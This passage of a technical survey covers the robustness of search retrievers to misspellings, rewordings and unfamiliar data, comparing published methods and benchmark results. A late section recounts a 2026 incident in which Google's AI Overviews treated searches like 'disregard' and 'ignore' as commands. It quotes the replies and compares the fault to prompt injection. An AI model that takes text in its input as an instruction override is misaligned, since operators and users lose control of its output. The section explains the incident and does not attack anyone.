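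Scores from different papers are hard to compare, but Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, retrained all of these methods except the 2024 loss under the same settings. They added their own method, dual self-teaching, in which the model learns both which passages answer a query and which queries a passage answers. The second task pushes different queries apart, so a misspelled query is less likely to end up among the wrong neighbours. Dual self-teaching also uses 40 misspellings per query, while the other methods use one. The table gives MRR@10 on MS MARCO, with one error in each misspelled query.

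| Training | BERT, clean | BERT, misspelled | CharacterBERT, clean | CharacterBERT, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.321 | 0.162 |
| Augmentation | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.326 | 0.258 |
| Augmentation and query alignment | 0.335 | 0.234 | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| Self-teaching | 0.333 | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.274 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.336 | 0.260 | 0.332 | 0.288 |

Augmentation, the simplest method, provides about three-quarters of the total improvement with either BERT or CharacterBERT. CharacterBERT scores only 0.019 higher than BERT under ordinary training but 0.031 higher when both are trained on misspelled queries, so reading letters seems to help more when the model has trained on errors. With dual self-teaching and CharacterBERT, a spelling error lowers the score by 13% relative to the clean query, compared with 57% for BERT with ordinary training.

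About half of dual self-teaching's advantage over self-teaching comes from the extra misspellings. With BERT, self-teaching scored 0.237 with one misspelling per query and 0.249 with 40, and adding dual self-teaching's second direction raised the score to 0.260. Dual self-teaching also scored 0.260 with 20 misspellings per query, and training took 23 hours instead of 31. In 2024, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas added their multi-positive loss to dual self-teaching, which raised the score by only 0.002.

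These errors are all synthetic, but Tasawong and colleagues also tested the 60 real misspelled queries that Zhuang and Zuccon had collected. On these queries, dual self-teaching raised nDCG@10 over ordinary training from 0.268 to 0.529 with CharacterBERT and from 0.276 to 0.432 with BERT, so training on synthetic errors helps with real ones. The corrected queries scored 0.673 with both models, so misspellings still lowered the score by 21% with CharacterBERT and 36% with BERT. The true losses could be somewhat different, because people judged only passages that seven earlier models had ranked in their top ten, and a good passage that nobody judged adds nothing to a newer model's score.

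### Pretraining on misspelled text

Augmentation, query alignment and self-teaching all start from a language model trained on little misspelled text. Zhuang's 2023 method, ToRoDer, adds another round of pretraining before the retrieval training. It starts from BERT and uses a twelve-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder.

Take the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A program masks some words, say "capital", and misspells others, so that "Australia" becomes "Austrlia". The encoder reads the altered sentence, predicts the masked word and produces a single vector for the whole text. The decoder receives that vector and the sentence with both "capital" and "Australia" masked, and has to predict both. With two layers it can't work out much from context, so the encoder has to pack as much as possible into the vector, including the correct form of the word it saw misspelled. The training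 loss is the sum of the two networks' prediction losses, each of the form

L = −(1/|M|) Σ log P(xᵢ | input)

where M is the set of masked positions and xᵢ the original token at position i. Afterwards the decoder is no longer needed, and the encoder becomes the starting point for a dense retriever.

Retrieval training has three stages, all of which use self-teaching. The first stage uses irrelevant passages from BM25, and the second uses harder ones that the retriever from the first stage ranked too high. The third trains the retriever to imitate a cross-encoder's scores for both clean and misspelled queries.

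Zhuang reports that ToRoDer did significantly better than existing dense retrievers on misspelled queries without losing quality on clean ones. The best existing retriever on MS MARCO, CharacterBERT with self-teaching, had an MRR@10 of 0.262. ToRoDer also narrowed the gap with pipelines that correct spelling before searching, which had outperformed typo-aware fine-tuning alone.

Some of the improvement probably comes from generally stronger training. In Zhuang and Zuccon's 2022 experiments, ANCE, a retriever trained on hard irrelevant passages but no misspelled queries, scored 0.200 on misspelled queries. Their plain BERT retriever scored 0.136, and BERT with augmentation scored 0.215. Still, Zhuang's ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, indicate that the typo-aware pretraining is necessary for the best results.

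Campos and colleagues got the opposite result when they aligned a BERT model on 100 million altered queries before training it for retrieval. On Natural Questions, the share of queries with a relevant passage in the first 20 results fell from 79.7% to 75.0% for clean queries and from 67.8% to 67.2% for misspelled ones. They suspect that the later retrieval training made the model forget what it had learned about errors. ToRoDer may avoid this because its retrieval training also includes misspelled queries, but its pretraining task is too different to tell whether that is the reason.

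### Retraining only the query encoder

Changing the encoder that produces document vectors makes the stored vectors out of date, and the engine has to encode the whole collection again. Contrastive Alignment Post Training (CAPOT), the main proposal of Campos and colleagues, avoids this by leaving the document encoder alone. It starts from a finished retriever and retrains only the query encoder, f, while keeping a frozen copy of the original, f₀. The two main parts of the loss are

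L_align = max(0, ‖f(q) − f(q′)‖² − ‖f(q) − f(q⁻)‖² + ε)

L_anchor = max(0, ‖f(q) − f₀(q)‖² + εₐ)

L_align is zero once the altered query q′ is at least ε closer to the clean query than a random other query is. L_anchor keeps the clean query's vector near its original position, where it matches the stored document vectors. Without L_anchor, ranking accuracy collapsed. A third loss term, which compares the old and new encoders' rankings, improved the results slightly.

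In these experiments, the untreated retriever found a relevant passage in its first 20 results for 71.6% of clean MS MARCO queries and 41.8% of misspelled ones, a relative loss of 42%. CAPOT reduced that loss to 25%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 54% on misspelled queries and recovers about 12 of the 30 percentage points lost to misspellings.

However, CAPOT also lowers scores on clean queries. Campos and colleagues put the loss at 2.5%, but that figure is for Natural Questions. On MS MARCO, MRR@10 fell by 21%. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the share of misspelled queries in the traffic above which CAPOT would raise the average score.

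| Dataset and measure | Clean, before | Clean, after | Misspelled, before | Misspelled, after | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, MRR@10 | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.170 | 0.227 | 55% |
| MS MARCO, accuracy in first 100 | 0.888 | 0.797 | 0.587 | 0.725 | 40% |
| Natural Questions, accuracy in first 20 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.678 | 0.755 | 20% |
| TriviaQA, accuracy in first 20 | 0.794 | 0.785 | 0.727 | 0.767 | 18% |

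On MS MARCO, CAPOT would lower a search engine's average MRR@10 unless more than half of its queries contained errors. It would also lower accuracy in the first 100 results unless about 40% of queries contained errors. Some of the MS MARCO figures are odd, though. After CAPOT was applied, queries with two words swapped scored 0.282, well above the 0.254 for unaltered queries, and nothing in the method explains why.

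An operator could limit any loss of accuracy on correctly spelled queries by keeping both query encoders, since they share one index, and sending only suspected misspellings to the new one. Campos and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, with several encoders for different kinds of altered query. The operator would need a reliable way to detect misspellings, and a search engine that can detect them may be able to correct them instead.

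### Clean queries, the index and unfamiliar errors

Augmentation, query alignment and self-teaching had a small and usually positive effect on clean queries. They changed the clean MS MARCO score by about 0.01 at most in experiments by Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, Zhuang and Zuccon, and Tasawong and colleagues.

Unlike the other experiments, those of Campos and colleagues on MS MARCO found that augmentation lowered MRR@10 on both clean queries (from 0.324 to 0.207) and misspelled ones (from 0.170 to 0.150). Their augmentation mixed ten kinds of alteration, including machine paraphrases that sometimes changed the meaning of the query, which may partly explain the drop. Since three other groups of experiments contradict it, this result is a poor basis for rejecting augmentation. It also probably exaggerates CAPOT's advantage over augmentation on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, where augmentation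 worked normally, the two methods were about equally accurate on misspelled queries (75.6% and 75.5%), but augmentation scored 79.6% on clean ones and CAPOT 77.8%.

CAPOT can reuse an existing index because it leaves the document vectors unchanged, while all the other methods, as tested, change them. On Natural Questions, augmentation took 26 hours of training and about another day to build the index. CAPOT took one hour on the same dataset and five hours on MS MARCO. The time saved matters to an operator who already has a working retriever, but one who is about to train a new retriever has to build an index anyway, so augmentation adds little time. CharacterBERT and ToRoDer also require a specially pretrained language model. Campos and colleagues object that new language models appear too quickly for researchers to make a typo-aware version of each.

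Much less is known about **kinds of error not seen in training**. The main experiments used the same kinds of error for training and testing, often from the same generator. Even the 60 real queries are a weaker test than they seem, because Zhuang and Zuccon chose 15 each with an inserted letter, a deleted letter, two swapped letters and a substituted letter, which are the kinds of error their generator produces.

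Zhuang used a broader test set from a commercial search engine, with 31,719 queries and an average of six real misspelled versions of each. Training on synthetic errors was effective there too. But a spell-checker supplied the correct forms, and users' clicks determined which passages counted as relevant, so the set probably leaves out the worst errors: those the spell-checker couldn't correct or that kept users from finding anything worth clicking.

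Training a retriever on one kind of alteration doesn't guarantee that it will handle that alteration better. CAPOT's training included paraphrases, yet accuracy on paraphrased Natural Questions queries fell from 72.0% to 71.6%. CAPOT's benefit did carry over between sources of queries. When Campos and colleagues aligned a TriviaQA retriever on unrelated web queries, its accuracy on misspelled questions rose from 72.7% to 75.6%, nearly as much as with TriviaQA's own questions, but its loss on clean questions was about three times as large. An operator working with another alphabet would first have to write a new error generator, because most of these experiments used one designed for English.

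### Retrievers built on large language models

All these experiments used BERT or CharacterBERT, so it is unclear whether the methods also help retrievers built on large language models. The general LLM retrievers that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 lost only 6% to 12% on misspelled MS MARCO queries without any of this training. Even a perfect method would raise their nDCG@10 on such queries by only about 0.03 to 0.05. If one query in ten contained an error, the average over all queries would rise by at most 0.005, and a loss of about 0.006 on clean queries would cancel that gain. CAPOT lost more than ten times as much on clean MS MARCO queries, although its loss was measured in MRR@10.

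One explanation for the robustness of LLM retrievers is that their web training data contains misspelled text, which would amount to a crude form of typo-aware pretraining. Of the other methods, augmentation and self-teaching would be easier to apply to these retrievers because they need only misspelled queries and a change to the training. Replacing the tokenizer, as CharacterBERT does, would in practice mean pretraining the language model again. Keeping the stored document vectors would matter more than it did with BERT, because encoding millions of passages with a model of 8 billion parameters takes far more computation.

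DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which lost about 27%, are the best candidates for a test. If their retrieval training made them fragile, adding misspelled queries to that training would be an easy first thing to try.

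## Rewordings, keyword queries and queries mistaken for commands

A correctly spelled query can still get worse results than another query with the same meaning, and people who want the same information rarely type the same words. To build UQV100, a public dataset of search queries, researchers gave crowd workers short background stories and asked what they would search for. One story was about someone who has heard of a cheap computer called the Raspberry Pi and wonders what it costs. Even after spelling correction, there were an average of 57.7 different queries per story.

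Two of those queries were "cures for a bald spot" and "cures for baldness". BM25 may treat "baldness" and "bald" as the same word after stemming, but for the longer query it also scores matches on "spot", which favours passages about removing stains. A dense retriever gives the two queries slightly different vectors, which can change the passages it returns, as a misspelling can.

### Types of rewording

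Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, took pairs of UQV100 queries written for the same story and labelled how they differed. In 57% of the changes, the wording differed but the meaning stayed the same. In the rest, one query was broader or narrower than the other, or covered a different aspect of the subject.

They then wrote programs that make the meaning-preserving changes automatically. Besides misspellings, these programs produce four types of change:

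| Change | Original query | Altered query |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | what is durable medical equipment consist of | what is long lasting medical equipment consist of |
| Paraphrase | define visceral | what is visceral |
| Word order | right pelvic pain causes | causes pelvic pain right |
| Stopwords removed | what is durable medical equipment consist of | durable medical equipment consist |

The paraphrase in the table lowered a BERT cross-encoder's nDCG@10 by 38%, and the new word order lowered it by 46%. The drop was much smaller for most queries. Penha and colleagues tested seven ranking models, from BM25 to a cross-encoder built on Google's T5 language model, on 43 web queries. The models' nDCG@10 averaged 0.57 on the original queries. On average, it fell by 0.25 for misspellings, 0.08 (about 14%) for synonyms and paraphrases together, 0.05 for keyword versions of questions and less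 than 0.01 for changes in word order.

The neural models in these tests reranked BM25's top 100 results. Across all types of query change, the pipelines lost about 20% of their effectiveness. The loss was only 9% when BM25 searched with the original query and the reranker alone received the altered one, so more than half of the loss came from first-stage retrieval. Missing relevance labels don't explain the loss, because the top ten results for the altered queries contained slightly more labelled documents than those for the original queries.

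Some rewordings improved the results. An engine that could always choose the best version of each query would have scored 0.08 higher than with the original wording, which is one reason for the interest in query rewriting.

### What rewordings cost LLM retrievers

Li and colleagues applied the same scheme to their eight dense retrievers. The examples below are from Natural Questions, and the drop rates are from MS MARCO.

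| Change | Example | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "when did the apple iphone se come out" → "when did the apple iphone se arriving out" | 22–27% |
| Paraphrase | "why does king from tekken wear a mask" → a headline-style version that begins "Why the King of Tekken" | 13–20% |
| Stopwords removed | "where does the donkey talk in the bible" → "donkey talk bible" | 3–10% |

The general LLM retrievers lost only 6% to 12% to misspellings on this dataset, less than they lost to synonyms. One likely reason is that a misspelling usually has one obvious correction, whereas a synonym is a real word with its own associations. The LLM retrievers' advantage over the smaller models was also much smaller here than on misspellings. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models lost less to synonyms and missing stopwords, but size made less difference for paraphrases and changes in word order.

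Paraphrases reduced retrieval performance by only about 3% on HotpotQA. Li and colleagues suggest that query length is part of the reason. Queries average eighteen words in HotpotQA and six in MS MARCO, so changing one word alters a smaller share of a HotpotQA query, and the remaining words often carry enough meaning to find the right documents. The drop on Natural Questions, which has nine words per query, fell between the other two.

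FiQA fits this account less well. Its queries average eleven words, more than those of Natural Questions, yet Li and colleagues group it with MS MARCO as the datasets where paraphrases do the most damage. They suggest that the specialised wording of financial questions may contribute. The datasets also differ in subject and type of document, so comparing four of them can't isolate the effect of query length. A better test would compare short and long versions of the same questions.

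Extra words also don't help if they are irrelevant. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite questions in several ways. One rewrite turned "when does the cannes film festival take place" into a long sentence that mentioned film-makers, actors and "the picturesque city of Cannes in France". This padding hurt BM25 more than the two dense retrievers, presumably because BM25 raises a document's score for each added word it matches. On a biomedical dataset, padding hurt BM25 even more than misspelling a quarter of the words did. Making the tone more formal had the least effect on both types of retriever.

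### Word order and keyword queries

Swapping two words in a query doesn't change BM25's results, because BM25 ignores word order, but it can change a dense retriever's. On Natural Questions, the BERT-type model Contriever lost only about 3% after such a swap, while several LLM retrievers lost more. The difference was smaller and less consistent on MS MARCO and HotpotQA.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the direction of attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. In BERT, each token's vector depends on the tokens before and after it. In most large language models, it depends only on the tokens before it, and the retriever usually uses the last token's vector to represent the whole query. Swapping two words changes the text that precedes many of the later tokens, which could change the final vector more than it would in BERT.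 GTE, an LLM retriever with attention in both directions, was about as stable as the BERT-type models.

To test this, Li and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen3 retriever bidirectional attention and fine-tuned it on MS MARCO, but its robustness did not consistently improve. The test is inconclusive because earlier work suggests a model needs much more training to adapt to such a change. GTE's stability could also come from its training data, which its developers haven't fully documented.

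A small loss from swapped words isn't always a good sign. One altered query was "who back the doc in plays to the future", which breaks up the film title *Back to the Future*. A retriever that returns the same results for this query may be largely insensitive to word order, and would then also confuse queries in which order matters.

Removing stopwords had little effect on MS MARCO, where many queries are already strings of keywords. It could do more harm on full questions. BGE-M3, a BERT-type model, lost about 20% on Natural Questions and 16% on HotpotQA, the largest losses of any retriever in the study. Older results from Penha and colleagues also suggest that models built on pretrained language models work better with full questions, because keyword versions lowered nDCG@10 by 0.05 for those models and by 0.03 for keyword-matching methods.

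ReasonEmbed failed on some types of question even when the wording was unaltered. Li and colleagues sorted the queries from 30 datasets by type and estimated nDCG@10 for each type, adjusting for dataset difficulty. On how-to questions, ReasonEmbed scored 0.002 and BM25 scored 0.262. On requests for advice or recommendations, they scored 0.008 and 0.299. Li and colleagues think ReasonEmbed's training and prompt may be poorly suited to such questions, but their analysis can't confirm this. The two other retrievers trained for reasoning didn't have this problem.

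### When the altered query means something else

A drop rate is a fair measure only if the same documents are relevant to the original and altered queries. Penha and colleagues checked the altered queries by hand and accepted fewer than 38% of those in which words had been replaced with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. One program had turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". A search engine is arguably right to return different documents for "blackness energy", but its score falls because the relevance labels are for dark energy.

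Li and colleagues took each query's synonyms from either WordNet or a set of word vectors, chosen at random. For web queries, Penha and colleagues accepted 37% of the WordNet synonyms and 63% of those from the word vectors, so about half of Li and colleagues' queries would pass the same check. Li and colleagues don't describe a similar check, and their example includes "arriving out", which an English speaker would not type. Part of the 22% to 27% loss therefore probably comes from rankers responding correctly to bad rewordings.

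Paraphrasing programs can also bias results the other way, by returning some queries unchanged. Penha and colleagues rejected such copies from both of their paraphrasing methods. Li and colleagues used the same two approaches. Any copies in their data would make paraphrases look less harmful than they are, because search results don't get worse when the query is unchanged. Some of the difference between synonyms and paraphrases may come from the programs that produced them.

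Changes of meaning can't account for the whole loss, though. Penha and colleagues say that they evaluated only the rewordings they had accepted, and the average loss of 0.08 remained. (Their scores for individual methods are harder to trust. With WordNet synonyms, BERT's nDCG@10 fell from 0.645 to 0.447 over the 43 queries. They say that they put the original query back wherever they had rejected a rewording, which leaves only 16 altered queries. Each of these would have had to lose 0.53 on average, far too much to fit with an overall average of 0.08.)

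### Equivalent queries at one online retailer

Queries that shoppers typed avoid clumsy machine synonyms. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robustness Analysis of E-Commerce Ranking System*, compared the top 20 products for more than 26 million pairs of English queries at one large, unnamed retailer. They paired queries, such as "battery AA" and "AA battery", that matched after a program removed differences in word order, word endings and minor words.

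They had no reliable relevance labels, so they measured only how much the two lists differed. Their Ranking Distance Score adds up a contribution from every product in either list. A product at rank p₁ in one list and p₂ in the other contributes

| 1 / log₂(p₁ + 1) − 1 / log₂(p₂ + 1) |

which uses the same discount for lower ranks as nDCG. A product that is in only one of the lists, at rank p, contributes

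1 / log₂(p + 1) + 1 − 1 / log₂(m + 1)

where m is the last rank in that list. Swapping the products at ranks 3 and 4 adds 0.14 to the total, and swapping those at ranks 1 and 2 adds 0.74. Kendall's tau, an older measure of agreement between rankings, treats both swaps alike.

Wang and colleagues then rescale the total so that 0 means identical lists and 1 means no match. In their example with lists of four products, swapping the last two gives a distance of 0.05, and replacing them with two new products gives 0.62.

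Most equivalent queries got very different lists. Among 1,000 pairs that recurred every month from April to August 2023, 57.7% had a distance of at least 0.8 and only 0.5% had a distance below 0.2. The top three products for "purple dress for women" and "women purple dress" had nothing in common. The worst pairs differed in one of eight ways:

- a preposition, as in the purple dress example
- an abbreviation, such as "inch" written as a symbol
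- singular or plural
- word order ("red watch" and "watch red")
- an article ("heels" and "the heels")
- punctuation
- spacing ("24 x 20" and "24x20")
- plus signs between the words

To check whether the pairs were equivalent, Wang and colleagues asked 50 shoppers to judge 50 pairs each. They report that 80% of the participants considered 80% of the pairs identical and expected the same results. Some of the remaining pairs may differ in meaning. The paper treats "motor skate" and "skate motor" as different searches, although ignoring word order would pair them.

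The distance score also doesn't measure quality. A retailer may stock thousands of purple dresses, and two different selections of them can be equally good. An engine that returned the same useless list for both queries would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues accept that inconsistent lists are not necessarily errors, but think they may confuse customers.

Past customer behavior may explain the inconsistency more than language does. Retail rankings depend heavily on what earlier customers clicked and bought, and two wordings of the same request can have different click and purchase histories. Averaging each query's rankings over the five months reduced the share of pairs in the worst band from 57.7% to 47.1%, so some of the inconsistency probably came from changes over time.

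Language models may still help. Two of the retailer's experimental language-model rankers, with 48 million and 500 million parameters, were much more consistent than the ranker in use, although the paper gives no relevance scores for them. GPT-4 also recognised 99.5% of 400 equivalent pairs as equivalent, but the test included no pairs with different meanings, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

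### Searches that Google mistook for commands

In May 2026, the AI Overviews feature in Google's search engine treated some ordinary words as instructions. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes AI Overviews as summaries that Google's Gemini models write from indexed web pages. Google shows them at or near the top of the results.

On May 22, people who searched Google for "disregard" got a chatbot's reply instead of a definition. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) quotes the reply as "Understood. Message disregarded", with a large white space below it. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) quotes "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." Searches for "ignore", "stop", "remember" and "forget" had the same problem, while searches for most other words still returned definitions.

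The fault was intermittent. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports that a search in a private browser window returned the normal definition once and the faulty reply the next time. PhoneArena's *AI may have broken Google in the funniest way you can imagine* reports the faulty reply on one Google account and the definition on another. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, but Google may also have been introducing a fix gradually, and there isn't enough evidence in these reports to tell which explanation is right.

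Google said the same day that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that it would release a fix soon. It told MacRumors that the fault was unrelated to the redesigned search page it had announced three days earlier.

PPC Land's *Liz Reid says paywalls kill traffic and AI Mode favors niche publishers* (2026) reports a fuller explanation that Reid, the head of Google Search, gave in a podcast on June 26. She said Google had been extending its definitions to many more words and languages, and with some of the new words, the AI system "thought it was a command instead of a definition." Google had fixed the fault by the time she spoke.

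Reid's explanation fits what users saw, but it omits how the query reached the model. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the user's query as text, and a query of only "disregard" looks much like a message to a chatbot. Ambiguity is probably not the full explanation, though, because Android Authority found that adding "definition" to the search didn't seem to help. The fault resembles prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a document, except that here the user supplied the text and nobody intended an attack.

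The fault affected the generated summary, and there is no sign that it affected the ranking. Engadget and MacRumors both found links to online dictionaries further down the page, so the engine had still retrieved suitable pages for the query. An nDCG@10 score calculated on those links alone might not have fallen, but users were still worse off because they had to scroll past a useless reply to reach them. The reports don't establish whether the dictionary pages were in the input to the model that wrote the reply.

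An LLM ranker also receives the query as part of a prompt, so a word such as "ignore" could in principle disrupt the order of the results. None of these news reports tested for this, which would require comparing the ranked links for such words with those for ordinary words.

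## Unfamiliar topics, new document collections and change over time

A retriever can do badly on a correctly spelled, clearly worded query if its training included nothing like it. A model trained on MS MARCO has learned from web searches and ordinary web pages. Its operator may then use it to search scientific papers, a shop's catalogue or last week's news. Four kinds of change can separate training from use:

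- The queries change. Users ask about new subjects, or in a form that was rare in training, while the documents stay the same.
- The documents change, as when a model trained on web pages has to search medical papers. The queries usually change too.
- The pairing of documents with queries changes. A reranker meets familiar queries and a familiar collection, but an updated retriever sends it different candidates for each query.
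- Time passes. Pages appear and vanish, interests move on, and a page that answered a query last year may be wrong today.

Google says that 15% of its daily searches are ones it has never seen before, but many of these are probably rewordings of familiar requests. The figure is also a poor guide to how many queries are new to a particular model, because a training set holds only a tiny fraction of the queries that Google has logged.

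### Why early dense retrievers lost to BM25

For some time, researchers mostly tested neural retrievers on queries from the same source as the training queries, which hid the models' weakness on unfamiliar data. BEIR, a benchmark that Thakur and colleagues released in 2021, tests models zero-shot on 18 datasets. The tasks include question answering, fact checking and finding the papers that a given paper cites.

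As Lupart, Formal and Clinchant (2022) recount in *MS-Shift*, dense retrievers such as DPR, one of the first built on BERT, scored below BM25 overall. Cross-encoders and ColBERT held up better, as did a keyword index expanded with queries that a language model predicted for each document.

BM25 has an advantage here because it learns almost nothing in advance. It computes its word weights from the new collection, so a rare drug name gets a high weight immediately. A dense retriever has to embed that name using whatever it learned about similar text during training.

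BEIR results can't show which change lowers ranking quality, though, because the datasets differ from MS MARCO in subject, document type, query length and task all at once. Some datasets are also harder than others for any model.

### Changing one property of the queries at a time

Lupart and colleagues kept the MS MARCO collection and removed one group of queries at a time from the training set.

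For topics, they sorted the queries into 100 clusters by vector similarity, picked the five that lay farthest apart, and merged each with its neighbours until it had about 25,000 queries. The five groups roughly cover names and public figures, dated events, prices and units, medical treatments, and biology and physics. For intent, they made one group of "what" queries and requests for definitions, one of "how" queries, and one of "who", "when", "where" and "which" queries. For length, they split the queries at the median of six words.

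They tested each group with a model that was not trained on it and with models that were. Because both use the same test queries, the difference in score doesn't depend on how hard the group is. The table gives the average relative loss in MRR@10, calculated from their results, with the range across groups in brackets. SPLADE is a BERT-based model that gives each text a weight for many vocabulary words, including words that the text doesn't contain, so that an inverted index can store the weights.

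| Model | Unseen topic | Unseen question word | Unseen length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 11% (8–18%) | 19% (16–25%) | 10% (7–13%) |
| SPLADE | 6% (1–12%) | 15% (6–27%) | 7% (4–10%) |
| ColBERT | 4% (2–9%) | 9% (5–14%) | 4% (3–5%) |
| Cross-encoder | 5% (2–10%) | 10% (8–14%) | 13% (11–14%) |

Of the four models, the dense retriever lost the most on unseen topics and, on average, on unseen question words. All four models lost more on unseen question words than on unseen topics, and leaving "how" queries out of training did the most harm. The dense retriever scored 0.260 on "how" queries when it had trained on them and 0.196 when it hadn't.

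Even 0.196 is well above BM25's 0.147, and no model fell below BM25 in any of these tests. Lupart and colleagues think this is because the task and collection stayed the same. If so, unfamiliar queries alone don't explain the BEIR results, and much of the performance loss there came from new documents and new tasks.

They also looked for a way to predict the loss without relevance labels. One measure is the weighted Jaccard similarity between the vocabularies of two sets of queries:

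J(S, T) = Σ min(Sₖ, Tₖ) / Σ max(Sₖ, Tₖ)

where Sₖ and Tₖ are the shares of all words that word k makes up in each set. Suppose the training queries contain only "cost" and "mean", at 50% each, and the new queries contain "cost" (20%), "mean" (30%) and "dosage" (50%). The minimums add up to 0.5 and the maximums to 1.5, so J is 0.33. In the experiments, the loss shrank as J rose, for topics and question words alike. With only eight groups of queries, this is a rough guide and not a formula for the loss.

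A second measure, which works for single queries, is the average similarity between a new query's vector and those of the training queries, as computed by a trained dense retriever. Ranking quality fell more for queries farther from the training set, even when SPLADE or ColBERT ranked the results. An operator could calculate either measure before launch, or on live traffic to detect drift.

A new task can harm retrieval far more than a new topic. In *On the Robustness of Generative Retrieval Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained three retrievers on one task at a time, always with Wikipedia as the collection. One was DPR, which compares vectors, and the other two were generative retrievers, which output a page's title instead.

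A retriever's performance on one new task is a poor guide to its performance on another. Retrievers trained on question answering scored only 3% to 4% lower on fact checking than retrievers trained on fact checking itself. But on entity linking, where the model has to find the page about a name in a passage, one generative retriever's R-precision fell from 0.901 to 0.098 when it was trained on question answering instead of entity linking. R-precision is the share of relevant pages among the first R results for a query with R relevant pages.

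### Newer retrievers on 30 datasets

The general LLM retrievers have reversed the BEIR result. Li and colleagues tested BM25 and eight dense retrievers on 30 datasets. Three use MS MARCO's passages, 13 come from BEIR, 12 from BRIGHT and two from BrowseComp-Plus. BRIGHT's queries take some reasoning to match with a document, and BrowseComp-Plus has long, noisy web documents.

On the BEIR datasets, BM25 had an average nDCG@10 of 0.420, Contriever 0.473, and the three general LLM retrievers between 0.622 and 0.649. BM25 had the highest score on only one of the 30 datasets, Touché-2020, which has 49 queries for arguments on debatable topics. BM25 scored 0.444 on it, and the best dense retriever scored 0.357.

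BRIGHT is harder for all of them. BM25 averaged 0.145, about the same as Contriever (0.150) and better than BGE-M3 (0.122). The Qwen3 retriever reached 0.227. ReasonEmbed, which was trained for queries like BRIGHT's, averaged 0.379 and scored highest on nine of the 12 datasets. But it averaged 0.483 on BEIR, barely more than Contriever. Li and colleagues call this loss of breadth a "specialization tax".

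A plain average is not enough to compare types of task and query across these datasets, which range from 43 queries to 10,000. An average over all queries would mostly reflect the largest datasets, while an average over datasets would give 43 queries as much weight as 10,000. The datasets also differ greatly in difficulty, so if most how-to questions came from an easy dataset, how-to questions would look easy. Most of the dense retrievers score above 0.85 on Quora, a set of duplicate questions from that website, and none scores above 0.21 on BrowseComp-Plus. (The paper's text puts the best score on BrowseComp-Plus below 0.05, but its table gives Qwen3 0.201.)

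Li and colleagues therefore fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which describes each retriever's score on each query as a sum:

score = b₀ + b(retriever) + b(type) + b(retriever, type) + u(dataset) + v(query) + error

The b terms are fixed effects, the systematic differences that the researchers want to measure. One of them, b(retriever, type), lets a retriever be unusually good or bad at one type. The u and v terms are random effects, which average zero and account for how easy a particular dataset or query is. Leaving u and v out gives an estimate of what a retriever would score on a given type in a dataset of average difficulty.

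They fitted the model three times, for 11 types of task, eight types of query and five sources of documents. The table gives the average of the estimates in each case.

| Retriever | Types of task | Types of query | Sources of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.268 |
| Contriever | 0.369 | 0.390 | 0.354 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.383 | 0.419 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3, Linq, GTE | 0.479–0.491 | 0.465–0.471 | 0.460–0.482 |
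| ReasonIR | 0.413 | 0.367 | 0.378 |
| DIVER | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.382 |
| ReasonEmbed | 0.386 | 0.174 | 0.294 |

The three general LLM retrievers lead in every column. ReasonEmbed's average across query types is low partly because its estimates are near zero for how-to questions (0.002, against 0.262 for BM25) and requests for advice.

Those near-zero estimates are easy to misread because they don't weight datasets equally. Every retriever answered the same queries, so u and v cancel out when two retrievers are compared. This leaves their average difference over all queries of that type, which datasets with many queries still dominate. The mixed-effects model corrects only the general level of the scores for difficulty.

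The estimates for online forums and question sites, a group of nine datasets, depend heavily on Quora, which supplies 88% of the group's queries. ReasonEmbed's measured scores on the nine datasets range from 0.355 to 0.564, and it beat BM25 on all but Quora, where it scored 0.284 lower. Yet its estimate for the group is 0.045, compared with 0.266 for BM25. Weighting the score differences on all nine datasets by number of queries gives a gap of 0.22, the same as the gap between the two estimates.

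The how-to estimate of 0.002 may well have the same cause, because Quora is the largest dataset and many questions on such sites begin with "how". ReasonEmbed did much worse than BM25 on how-to questions on average, but the estimate doesn't mean that it returned almost nothing useful for them, since its lowest measured score on any of the 30 datasets is 0.129. The type of question may not explain the poor results either. The task on Quora is to find another question with the same meaning, and a retriever trained to find helpful documents could be poorly suited to that.

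Operators choosing a retriever should therefore look first at measured scores on the datasets most like their own. For argument retrieval, Qwen3's estimated score is far higher than BM25's (0.625 to 0.261), although BM25 scored higher on Touché-2020. That dataset has little effect on the estimates because it has only 49 queries, while the other argument dataset has 1,406.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar these datasets were to the newer retrievers. Li and colleagues suggest that scores on Wikipedia collections are high because so much training data comes from Wikipedia. Some of the gain since 2021 may come from training on similar material. That gain would still help an operator whose collection resembles Wikipedia, but not one with an archive of company documents.

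### When the retriever changes and the reranker does not

A cross-encoder can fail even when the queries and the collection resemble its training data. It usually trains on relevant documents and on irrelevant ones that a particular retriever returned. If the operator later replaces that retriever, or adds advertisements and popular items to the candidates, the cross-encoder has to score kinds of irrelevant documents that its training data never paired with such queries.

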